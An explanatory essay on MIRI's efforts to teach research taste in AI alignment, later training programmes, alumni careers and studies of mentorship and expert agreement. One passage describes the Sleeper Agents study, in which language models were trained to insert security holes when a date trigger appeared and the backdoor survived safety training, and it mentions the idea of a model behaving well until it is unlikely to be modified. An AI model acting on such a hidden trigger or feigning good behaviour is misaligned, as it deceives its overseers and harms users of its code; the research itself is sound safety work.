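Demski did want to work less privately. His impression was that secret research goes significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, whereas Soares had expected secrecy to help researchers think. Working in secret had also left Demski feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI always had the idea that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but he never knew what. He had begun holding some of his research calls where anyone could listen, which is also a way to pass on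 research taste that takes little extra effort.

### Wentworth's exercises

People outside MIRI were already trying to teach similar judgment. John Wentworth, who had attended MIRI's summer programme in 2019, mentored at MATS in the summer of 2022, where he tested his best guesses about how to produce strong researchers. *MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022) describes the methods.

Wentworth put participants in teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the others get their ideas across and writes up the work. He argues for combining theory with experiments because there are vastly more possible theories than useful ones. Researchers need a lot of information to narrow them down, which experiments can provide, but they need a theory to know what to look at. Each member was responsible for making sure one kind of work got done, though Wentworth encouraged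 everyone to do some of everything. He found theorists the hardest to recognize, because aspiring theorists are usually not very good at explaining things.

Wentworth credits Soares with the idea behind the third role, the facilitator, which is that turning a vague intuition into rigorous mathematics involves at most two people, and the second only helps. The facilitator resembles the receiver in MIRI's field guide, except that the receiver may attack a proposal once it is firm. The facilitator never suggests solutions or ways the idea could fail, because it is easy to replace someone's half-formed idea with a different one by accident.

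In one exercise, a pair practises this by turning an intuition into a mathematical conjecture. In Wentworth's example, a host wants to get ten people into a room for a party. If each person could be doing any of 100 things that night, there are 100<sup>10</sup> combinations, and the host wants one of them. To get it, the host's actions have to fit together, since the party will fail if half the invitations give a different date. The general claim is that anything that steers the world into a small set of outcomes has to act consistently. The pair then works out what kind of mathematical object each part of the claim is, and writes a formula.

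Finally, they compare the formula with the party by imagining small changes. For example, the host could have picked another night, as long as all ten invitations changed together. If the formula doesn't allow for that, it leaves out part of the idea. Throughout, the facilitator should keep asking for concrete physical examples, though Wentworth found that almost everyone was too polite about it.

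In other, shorter exercises, participants read the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and invented a concrete example after every sentence, or looked for three stable equilibria unlike any they had thought of before. They also estimated how long a program would take to run, then ran it, which gave them an immediate and impartial score. An exercise in designing quick experiments relied heavily instead on Wentworth personally telling each group how good its ideas were, and he thought it needed more work for that reason.

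Only one exercise, the "game tree of alignment", dealt directly with choosing a problem. Participants list strategies for aligning AI, how each one fails, how to patch it, how the patch fails, and so on. Once the tree is unmanageable, they look for obstacles that appear on many branches. About 15 people built one as a giant nested list, and many complained about the chaos.

Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on minor problems or dead ends, and he hoped the tree would get them to the central problems sooner. As evidence that such problems exist, he points out that he, Christiano and Garrabrant all arrived by different paths at essentially the same one, ontology identification. It includes the question of which part of a diamond-making program's model of the world represents diamond. He adds that Christiano reached it within months of adopting a similar method, after years on approaches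 that Wentworth considers dead ends.

Agreement among three experienced people is some evidence that the problem matters. But all three belonged to the same small field, and Wentworth judged which approaches were dead ends. A better test would be whether newcomers who had never heard of ontology identification arrived at it by building the tree.

Participants said they got a lot from doing each exercise once. Wentworth did not know how often participants should repeat the exercises, or whether the skills would last. The training took three weeks of a three-month programme, and he thought he would need closer to a year to produce researchers with his range of skills. They would have to learn far more technical material and practise on very hard problems. He had spent at least a month each on several, including the Collatz conjecture and a fast way to factor large numbers. He insisted that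 people should aim to solve the problem outright, even though they would probably fail, because that aim forces them to look for real insight and to find out early whether they are on the right track.

Wentworth was less hopeful about telling people what to work on. The most important advice in his *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) is to tackle the field's most important problems. He expected that most people not already convinced of this would have to learn it the hard way, as he had.

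### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

After MIRI closed its theory team, several small groups taught agent foundations. They included Dovetail, a research group led by former MIRI fellow Alex Altair; Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment; and AFFINE, which ran a residential seminar on what its organisers see as the deepest difficulties of alignment.

| Programme | Start | Length | Learners |
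|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail fellowship, first round | Late 2024 | 3 months, extended by about 4 | 4 |
| Dovetail fellowship, second round | Late 2025 | 10 weeks, up to a year for some | About 4 to 6 planned |
| Iliad Intensive, first round | April 2026 | 4 weeks | 16 |
| AFFINE seminar | 28 April 2026 | 1 month | 30 in person |

In his report on Dovetail's first round, Altair wrote that by mid-February 2025 he had paid the four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. They had written four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers, essentially because they had no results big enough for one. He thought useful progress in agent foundations takes longer than three months. It took about that long to get people up to speed, so he extended the fellowship.

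Altair had let the four fellows work on whatever interested them most, and they ended up with four different projects. This left them less to collaborate on, and he was less useful as a mentor because he found it hard to follow all the projects. In retrospect, he thought some of them would have been equally happy with another project that they could have shared. He was also unsure of his own ability, noting that he had not produced a result in three years of research.

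For the second round, Dovetail had a grant from ARIA, a British government research agency, so Altair and his colleague Alfred Harwood could keep some fellows for a year. Applicants discussed possible projects in an interview, then received £200 for six to ten hours' work turning their ideas into a proposal, which they defended in a second interview. This tested how they chose and shaped a problem before they joined.

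Fellows could propose their own project or choose from a list of examples. One example was to improve a theorem that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. At the end of the round, one fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, gave a Dovetail talk on extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their world. So a newcomer could get definite results within months if someone had already found a good question. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) posted an advertisement for another ten-week round.

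The Iliad Intensive is a taught course with 20 modules, one for each working day. According to Iliad's course materials, the agent foundations day covers self-trusting agents, logical induction, decision theory and other topics, so students get much of MIRI's public theory in about six and a half hours. Participants in April mostly liked the course, though the teaching was uneven and some were not convinced by the choice of topics.

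The materials also show that a quick course can teach someone an argument in an hour without teaching the judgment needed to notice a gap in it. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can lead it round in circles, charging a little for each trade. Students learn that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it has consistent preferences that a single scale of value can represent. A reader objected that this doesn't follow, roughly because an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid the losses, and another reader agreed that the point was important.

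For its later programmes, Iliad (2026) selected applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. Muehlhauser found in 2013 that strong mathematicians could still choose useless problems, so a lot depends on what the selected applicants do afterwards. Iliad also offers a mentored research fellowship of about three months. It added three more rounds in late 2026 because timelines were short and it wanted to bring people into the field sooner. MIRI had started from much the same premise about timelines but concluded that theory was no longer worth spending its money on.

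### A month at the whiteboard

AFFINE's methods were the closest to MIRI's. Its call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, invited newcomers to a country estate near Prague to learn and debate, and told them not to expect to produce new research. The mentors included Demski, Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy. But the organisers thought good mentors were scarce and that relying on one made people less independent, so the participants mostly taught each other. They used an app to offer explanations of topics they understood, and spent much of their time at whiteboards doing what MIRI's field guide called "transmitting".

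The organisers wanted people to think about the whole problem without worrying about output. They found that promising not to judge anyone on output wasn't enough, because participants didn't believe them and tried to work out what they secretly wanted. One participant, commenting on the AFFINE report, remembers a compulsory meeting halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to stop focusing so much on presentable work. It finally helped when the organisers said directly that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing that anyone could make much progress on in a month. Soares's team had similarly lost months to a misunderstanding about what its mentor hoped for.

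A month after the seminar, participants rated it 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their picture of the alignment problem. The organisers admit they can't measure whether people learned to think more freely, which was the seminar's aim. High scores are also weak evidence of later research, since first-time visitors to MIRI's 2013 workshops were nearly as happy and few of them went on to work on the problems independently.

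AFFINE's organisers argue that this skill is becoming more valuable because AI is getting very good at well-specified problems whose answers a computer can check. They expect AI to be worse at problems that nobody has framed yet, so progress would depend on people who can find the right questions. In a June 2026 funding request, AFFINE planned a second seminar for January and proposed to study Wentworth's training and MIRI's workshops beforehand. The organisers also wanted less scheduling and a regular mentor for each participant.

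Kosoy's training leaves much less to the learner. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited computing power. Around the time MIRI closed its team, ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that supported the agenda, reported that people she had mentored at MATS had produced work on bargaining and on how long simple computing machines take to run. For a 2026 summer fellowship run by another organisation, PIBBSS, she wanted people who had already proved original theorems. Fellows had to choose a project from her list, and would typically explain one of the agenda's existing ideas more rigorously. They could learn a lot of technique this way, but she had already made the main judgment about what was worth doing.

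Kosoy's group, CORAL, consisted of her and Alex Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked for money to hire and train a third researcher. She listed failing to find a suitable person, or hiring one who wasn't skilled enough, among the most likely ways the plan could fail. The appeal raised nothing. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, and some of that had come from MIRI, which was evidently still willing to fund some theory work outside the organization.

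### Benson-Tilsen's case against lists

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who worked on the hard parts of alignment for about a decade, thinks nobody can hand newcomers the right problems. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, probably written in late 2025, he tells them to read Yudkowsky's less mathematical work on alignment and not very much more. He writes that "there's no list" of the important problems, and he thinks people can't find out what they are by reading because the field has failed even to state them well.

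Benson-Tilsen assumes that newcomers already defer to other people on many important questions, usually without realizing it. Someone can spend years building a research career around an assumption he has never doubted. Benson-Tilsen wants people to find these assumptions and gradually investigate them for themselves. He also warns against an easy imitation of this, which is to ask what alignment even means. It's a good question, but people often ask it to avoid hearing what a more experienced researcher is trying to tell them.

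His main exercise is to propose a design for safe AI, break it, and repeat, perhaps five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. He recommends that beginners work on complete designs, because if they work only on components, they won't learn to spot shell games, in which the hard part of the problem always seems to be in some other component. When a proposal fails, he advises them to draw a conclusion much broader than the evidence supports, such as that no proposal can work unless it has a certain feature, and then try to refute it.

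He advises mentors to be firm but very abstract with motivated students, like a climbing coach who suggests trying a wider variety of methods rather than telling the climber where to put a foot. A mentor who tells a student to trust a particular person on a key question mainly teaches the student to defer. Thomas Kwa, who wished someone had given Soares's team well-defined problems, might have found such abstract guidance frustrating.

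This advice is hard to follow completely. A newcomer who reads Yudkowsky and little else will get their first picture of the problem from one person, which conflicts with the goal of avoiding deference. Benson-Tilsen gives no evidence for the advice and says he doesn't know how successful his own mentoring has been.

A reader pointed out that people with the potential to do such work have no way to show it, and may not know they have it. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem. He thought the obvious test would be to pay newcomers to investigate from scratch for one to four years, but that is expensive. He had suggested that perhaps ten people take a job and spend five hours a week on original alignment research. He didn't know whether this had worked for any of them, though he thought something like it might have worked for him and others who ended up at MIRI. He suspected that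 people who took jobs in AI safety tended to adopt their employers' opinions.

He also shares much of MIRI's pessimism about whether alignment research can succeed in time. He compares the task to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology, and most agent foundations research to mathematicians playing around. Their work would lead to calculus, which a moon mission needs, but only after a very long time. He thinks stopping the development of more capable AI is more important, and doesn't especially recommend that people take up alignment research.

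### MIRI's governance fellowship

When MIRI next trained researchers, it did give them a list. Its technical governance team studies how countries could agree to halt AI development and check that the others comply. Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, set out a programme of eight weeks at $1,200 a week, intended largely to find people to hire. Fellows would spend the first week choosing a scoped project from the team's list, or designing one of their own that fitted its agenda. They would then have seven weeks to work on it with the team's guidance. (Peter Barnett had been on Soares's team.)

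In 2019, MIRI had told newcomers to stop asking what the open questions were and start from their own. The governance team could be more directive because it knew what it was trying to achieve and could work backwards from that to specific questions. If countries agree to halt AI development, for example, inspectors will need to know whether a cluster of chips is secretly training a model. One suggested project was to find out which hardware signals distinguish training from other heavy computing, even when the operator is trying to hide it. Others concerned the US president's legal powers to stop AI development and the monitoring of chip production. Fellows would know how these questions related to the goal, even if they did the research badly.

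The fellowship ran in summer 2026. Afterwards MIRI published the two reading lists it had made for the fellows, one of them on how to do research, along with tips from the team. It did so partly because it had no plans to run another fellowship in the near future. In MIRI's experience, promising people had already spent significant time learning about the field before they joined a programme like this.

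## What the people MIRI trained went on to lead

Several people who worked or trained at MIRI later led research of their own. Their careers don't prove that MIRI could teach research taste, because a list of the best-known names would look impressive whatever MIRI had done. It is better to start with everyone who worked or trained there.

### The people on record

The candidates are the researchers and associates MIRI publicly named between 2013 and 2024, the six members of Soares's 2022 team, and the attendees of MIRI's programmes whose names are public.

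The first group has at least 14 researchers, not counting Yudkowsky and Soares, who did much of the teaching. Benya Fallenstein joined in 2014, and Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined in 2015 (MIRI 2016). Early in 2017, MIRI hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff from Google (MIRI 2017), and Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined by that summer. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) adds Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, who joined as engineers. Buck Shlegeris and the Haskell programmer Edward Kmett were on the team by late 2018, and Evan Hubinger followed in 2019. Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong were research associates, a looser role.

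This list has large gaps. MIRI expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020, but it never published the names of everyone it hired for its private research. MIRI's *Our Team* calls its list of researchers non-exhaustive. That list was also out of date in December 2024, when it still included Garrabrant and Demski, who had left that June. Some people drop out of the record without explanation. For example, Mihály Bárász had agreed to join in 2016, but he does not appear in MIRI's announcements of new researchers the following year.

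Records of who attended the programmes are worse. MIRI published the names of visitors to its 2015 workshops, and Pace lists who wrote posts at the 2019 summer programme, but his list mixes fellows with staff and includes several pseudonyms. There is no similar list for the 16 workshops MIRI ran for computer scientists in 2018 and 2019.

These gaps probably make MIRI's record look better than it was, because someone who founded a research group is easier to find than someone who attended a workshop, struggled for a year and took a job at a bank. The people hired for the private research, which largely failed, are also the hardest to trace.

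### Sixteen later careers

The table covers 14 people who often come up in discussions of MIRI's influence, plus two from the 2019 summer programme. "MIRI's test", which Soares described in 2015, selects problems that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power. The last column is a judgment based on the problems each person has worked on since, not on their own statements.

| Person | Role at MIRI | Kind of contact | Later work, with date | Still uses MIRI's test? |
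|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Researcher, 2015–2024 | Colleague | Independent research on agents (2024) | Yes |
| Abram Demski | Researcher, 2017–2024 | Colleague | Independent research; mentor at AFFINE (2026) | Yes |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate | Mostly remote | Leads CORAL (2026) | Partly |
| Jessica Taylor | Researcher, 2015–2017 | Colleague; led an agenda | Independent writing on AI and philosophy (2021) | Partly |
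| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Researcher from 2017 | Colleague | Reproductive genetics; advice on alignment (2025) | Partly |
| Andrew Critch | Researcher from 2015, on leave by mid-2017 | Colleague | Co-founded and ran the company Encultured AI (2022) | No |
| Buck Shlegeris | Researcher and recruiter by 2018 | Colleague | Leads Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit (2025) | No |
| Evan Hubinger | Researcher, 2019 to about 2022 | Colleague | Leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods (2025) | No |
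| John Wentworth | None; summer programme, 2019 | About two weeks | Independent theory of abstraction (2025) | Partly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | None; summer programme, 2019 | About two weeks | Leads the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts (2025) | No |
| Hjalmar Wijk | None; summer programme, 2019 | About two weeks | Lead author of a benchmark for AI research agents (2024) | No |
| Vivek Hebbar | Led the 2022 team | Mentored by Soares | Redwood Research (2025) | No |
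| Thomas Kwa | 2022 team | Mentored by Soares | METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do (2025) | No |
| Jeremy Gillen | 2022 team, from May 2023 | Mentored by Soares | Co-wrote a long critique of current training methods (2024) | Partly |
| Thomas Larsen | 2022 team, from early 2023 | Mentored by Soares | AI Futures Project (2025) | No |
| Peter Barnett | 2022 team; MIRI staff from December 2022 | Mentored by Soares | MIRI's technical governance team (2026) | No |

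Only the entries for Demski, Kosoy and Barnett date from 2026, so some of the others may have changed roles. MIRI still listed Barnett on its governance team in May 2026.

Nine of the 16 no longer choose problems by MIRI's test, or perhaps never did. The two who clearly do were on MIRI's payroll until it closed the theory team. Kosoy is a partial case because her agenda includes limited computing power in the problem from the start, whereas Soares wanted to set it aside at first. She has also drawn other people into that agenda. ALTER reported in 2024 that Alex Appel had joined its American sister project and that Gergely Szucs had used the theory to interpret quantum physics.

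The 2022 team dispersed most widely. Kwa had left because he wanted projects with better feedback. At METR, he became the lead author of a 2025 study that measured how long tasks take skilled people and then tested whether an AI could complete them, with each attempt giving a clear pass or fail.

After about a decade in alignment, Benson-Tilsen switched to reproductive genetics, and he now puts much of his effort into increasing the supply of talented people rather than training them. He works on genetics partly because he hopes that parents will one day be able to have more intelligent children, some of whom might solve problems like alignment.

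### Three careers

Garrabrant kept working on MIRI's problems. In 2015 Soares had named five big open questions and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Garrabrant "promptly developed logical induction", as Soares put it, after having the idea on his walk to work, and Soares counted this as progress on two or three of the five. Garrabrant later chose similar problems. In 2021 he presented finite factored sets, an alternative to Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. Pearl's theory normally starts from variables that someone has already chosen. For example, if a switch is up 70% of the time and a lamp matches it 90% of the time, one can't tell from the correlation between them which came first. But one can define a third variable, whether the two match. They match 90% of the time whether the switch is up or down, but about 95% of the time when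 the lamp is on and 79% when it is off. In Garrabrant's theory, this asymmetry is evidence that the switch came first. The problem passes MIRI's test because a faster computer would not have helped anyone who lacked the theory.

Hubinger found a way to experiment on a concern that had circulated at MIRI. His 2019 paper on learned optimization had argued that a model with its own goal might behave well until nobody was likely to modify it. He had no such model to study, so at the AI company Anthropic he and 38 co-authors, including Shlegeris, built some. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024) they trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training. The bad behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models, and training against it sometimes taught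 a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Because they had planted the behaviour, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce it. MIRI's test would probably not have selected this problem, which depends on how well particular training methods work on particular models. But without the earlier theory, researchers would have had little reason to build such a model.

Wentworth probably arrived with his views largely formed. Besides his post on markets, Pace lists three others that Wentworth wrote on the 2019 writing day, about causal diagrams with symmetry, simple statistical models embedded in larger systems, and time travel in Newcomb's problem. He is unlikely to have developed all these ideas from nothing in the 13 days since the programme began. He went on to study whether very different minds would use the same high-level concepts to summarize the world,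 which is closely related to ontology identification, the problem he says he and Garrabrant reached by different paths. MIRI may have given him mainly a vocabulary and an audience, which are useful to a researcher but are not training in how to choose a problem.

### Able, improved or converted

People who point to MIRI's successful alumni could mean that the alumni were talented, that MIRI made them better, or that they acquired MIRI's research taste. Any of these could be true without the others.

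The ability of the people MIRI trained is the easiest thing to show. The best evidence is work that people who do not share MIRI's assumptions judge to be good, and much of the work in the table would meet that standard. But many of these researchers were clearly able before MIRI hired them. Garrabrant had studied for a doctorate in mathematics, and Eisenstat and Herreshoff came from Google. MIRI (2018) said in its fundraiser that it generally hired agent foundations researchers from among people it already knew through online forums, local groups, visits and the summer programme, so it had seen how they thought before it offered them a job.

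Showing that MIRI improved the people it trained requires comparing them with similar people it did not train. Of the 60 applicants MIRI judged promising in 2013, 37 did not come to a workshop that year and could have served as a comparison group, but MIRI has never published a follow-up of the two groups. Even with a follow-up, the small numbers would make it hard to separate the effect of training from chance. Suppose one in ten promising applicants would end up leading research without MIRI's help. If MIRI trained 20 of them and the training had no effect, four or more would still end up leading research about 13% of the time, and MIRI would seem to have at least doubled their chances.

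The alumni's own accounts are more direct evidence, because they describe what changed and not just where people ended up. Gillen and Barnett were sure they had learned a lot from Soares's team, and Taylor thinks she did some of her best research at MIRI, but Kwa could not tell how much of his progress was due to MIRI. Benson-Tilsen gives some of the credit to doing original research alongside a job, which people can do without MIRI.

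These accounts seem sincere, but they come from a few people who chose to speak. People are also better at noticing that they have learned something than at judging what they would have learned elsewhere. A clever person in their twenties would probably become a better thinker after a year of thinking hard about almost anything.

It is harder still to show that people acquired MIRI's taste. Similar taste afterwards is weak evidence, because MIRI hired for it and they may have had it before they arrived.

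MIRI's own aims were also mixed. In the 2016 question session, Soares wrote that the ideal researcher has "their own set of big-picture views" about what an aligned AI would require, and that these views hold up well under scrutiny. Such a researcher works on parts of a plan for solving the whole problem rather than on whatever looks interesting. Someone who came to MIRI, formed a different plan and left to pursue it could meet this ideal better than someone who stayed.

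Influence at MIRI also went in both directions. By late 2016 the researchers were splitting their time between the 2014 agenda and a newer one, led by Taylor, on aligning systems built with machine learning. Soares described this as a natural result of hiring people with their own perspectives. Taylor said she would have a lot of difficulty thinking about alignment without thinking about how to train a system using feedback. In 2017 she and LaVictoire left and Critch went on leave. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI then announced that it would put relatively little work into her agenda over the next year. The remaining researchers may have disagreed with her about the agenda's importance or had too little time for it. Either way, the agenda depended on the few people who had chosen it, even though they had worked beside the others for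 nearly two years.

### Mentors and protégés in other sciences

Scientists who study careers have tried to separate talent from training with far more data. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017.

Ma and colleagues faced the same problem as anyone who wants to judge MIRI. Famous mentors attract talented students, so the students' success could be due to their own talent. Nobody can assign students to mentors at random, because it might damage their careers. Ma and colleagues instead compared mentors who later won a major prize with similar mentors who did not. They matched the mentors on 11 measures up to the year of the prize, including subject, citations, number of students and university rank, so students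 could not have used these measures to tell which mentor would win. If the future winner's students still did better, a likely explanation is that they had learned something these measures didn't capture.

The two groups of students looked similar at the start. They got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a smaller sample with IQ scores showed no significant difference. For about the first ten years, the future prizewinners' students were behind, with an average of 28 citations a year against 37, but they then overtook the others.

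| Student's later success | Raw ratio | Ratio after controls | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5–2.9 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Both of these, and in the top quarter for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.3 |

A ratio of 2.1 means the future prizewinners' students had 2.1 times the odds of success. The controls include the student's citations and co-authors, and how many students the mentor had. The ranges in the last column, calculated from the study's standard errors, show that mentoring is fairly clearly linked to winning prizes, but that the other two links could be close to nothing. Uzzi told Chemistry World that having such a mentor "doubled or quadrupled" the chance of a superstar career, which is more than the study's regressions support.

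Even the ratio for prizes may partly reflect selection. A student might have noticed that one professor asked better questions than another with the same number of citations, and students who notice such things are probably better at choosing problems themselves. A professor who is good at choosing problems may also be good at choosing students. The slow start is what one would expect from people who took on harder questions, but it doesn't show whether they learned to do so or were already inclined to.

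Ma and colleagues were most surprised to find that students did better if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor. Many people would have expected the best students to inherit a fashionable subject. The study suggests that mentors pass on tacit knowledge of how to select problems, frame questions and present results, which students can then use on new topics, but it did not measure this knowledge. Someone with strong ideas of their own may be more likely both to change topic and to succeed, even if changing topic does not help. Uzzi said in Kellogg Insight that it is up to the student to take the mentor's tacit knowledge and break new ground with it.

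Other research makes the advice look less certain. HKU Business School's *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* reports no relationship, among scientists in the United States, between how much students' research overlapped with their advisers' and how disruptive the students' early-career publications were. Both results could be right, because the advantage that Ma and colleagues found took about a decade to appear.

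If students often do best after leaving their mentor's topic, the nine people in the table who left MIRI's problems may still have learned a lot at MIRI. Hubinger's experiments would be a good example. But if MIRI gets credit for passing on its taste both when Garrabrant stays with its problems and when Hubinger leaves them, no career could count against MIRI. Someone who wants to use the alumni as evidence has to decide beforehand which careers would be failures.

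The researchers in the study knew which mentors had unusual skill because a prize committee later recognized those mentors' work independently. Nobody has an equivalent way to tell which mentors in agent foundations, MIRI's field, have judgment worth copying.

### How far experts agree

Someone can acquire MIRI's taste only if taste is consistent enough for two people to share. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced researchers agreed with each other about proposals for experimental AI safety research, as a first step towards testing whether AI models could judge proposals as those researchers do (the best model scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%).

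They began with 45 questions that might motivate a research project. One was why defences that did well on a benchmark kept failing against new attacks in real use. An AI model wrote three proposals for each question. Ten researchers, who had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people judging each set. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

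Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues compared people's preferences after discussion with those of the other pair who had judged the same proposals, and found 49% agreement. Agreement rose to 68% only where someone was strongly confident after the discussion. So researchers who work in pairs may convince each other without getting closer to what a third person would think.

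The benchmark keeps only the clearest pairs of proposals. One researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated 77% agreement with other researchers. That estimate often combines one person's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had judged both proposals, agreement was 83%.

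If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers independently pick it with the same probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For 77% agreement, *p* is about 87%, and for 53% it is about 62%. So even the low initial agreement is compatible with each researcher having some judgment. But researchers who read the same papers and work in the same offices will make the same mistakes, so they could agree just as often with much worse judgment.

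In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and another 9% because someone did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would fix most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views about how important, tractable or novel the work was. Experiments can often settle whether a technique works, but they can't settle how to weigh importance against tractability.

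None of these numbers apply directly to agent foundations, because all the proposals were for experiments and the judges were experimental researchers. Nobody carried out the projects for this study, so it measures agreement, not whether the preferred proposal was better. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A judge may be able to notice in six minutes that an experiment lacks a control group, but MIRI's researchers needed years to decide whether some of their own problems were worth the effort.

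Someone could still use the method to test whether MIRI passed on its taste. Researchers would choose between pairs of theoretical problems before training there, after training, and a year after leaving. Similar people who had never been at MIRI would judge the same pairs. If only the trained group moved towards the choices of MIRI's senior staff, this would be good evidence that they had acquired its taste, though not that the taste was good. The test would need far more than 92 pairs, because with 92, a rise in agreement from 60% to 70% could easily be chance.

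The closest thing to such a comparison for MIRI's theory is how outsiders reacted to logical induction. Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety research, asked experts to review preliminary results that led up to it, and they were unimpressed. Its advisers also doubted that logical uncertainty, decision theory or reasoning about smarter successors would matter for safety. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. MIRI released the finished paper that September, and Scott Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, thought it important. A machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding also reviewed the paper very positively, and in October 2017 Open Philanthropy cited that review as one reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years.

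So outsiders could recognize a good theorem once it existed, but they still didn't agree that MIRI was working on the right problems. In July 2017, ten months after the paper came out, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, explained why he found other approaches more promising. Soares thought much of the disagreement came from "diverging inchoate mathematical intuitions", which made it hard even to state.

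He and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, agreed that their disagreement was about how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. According to MIRI, some of the other advisers did not think this question was central.
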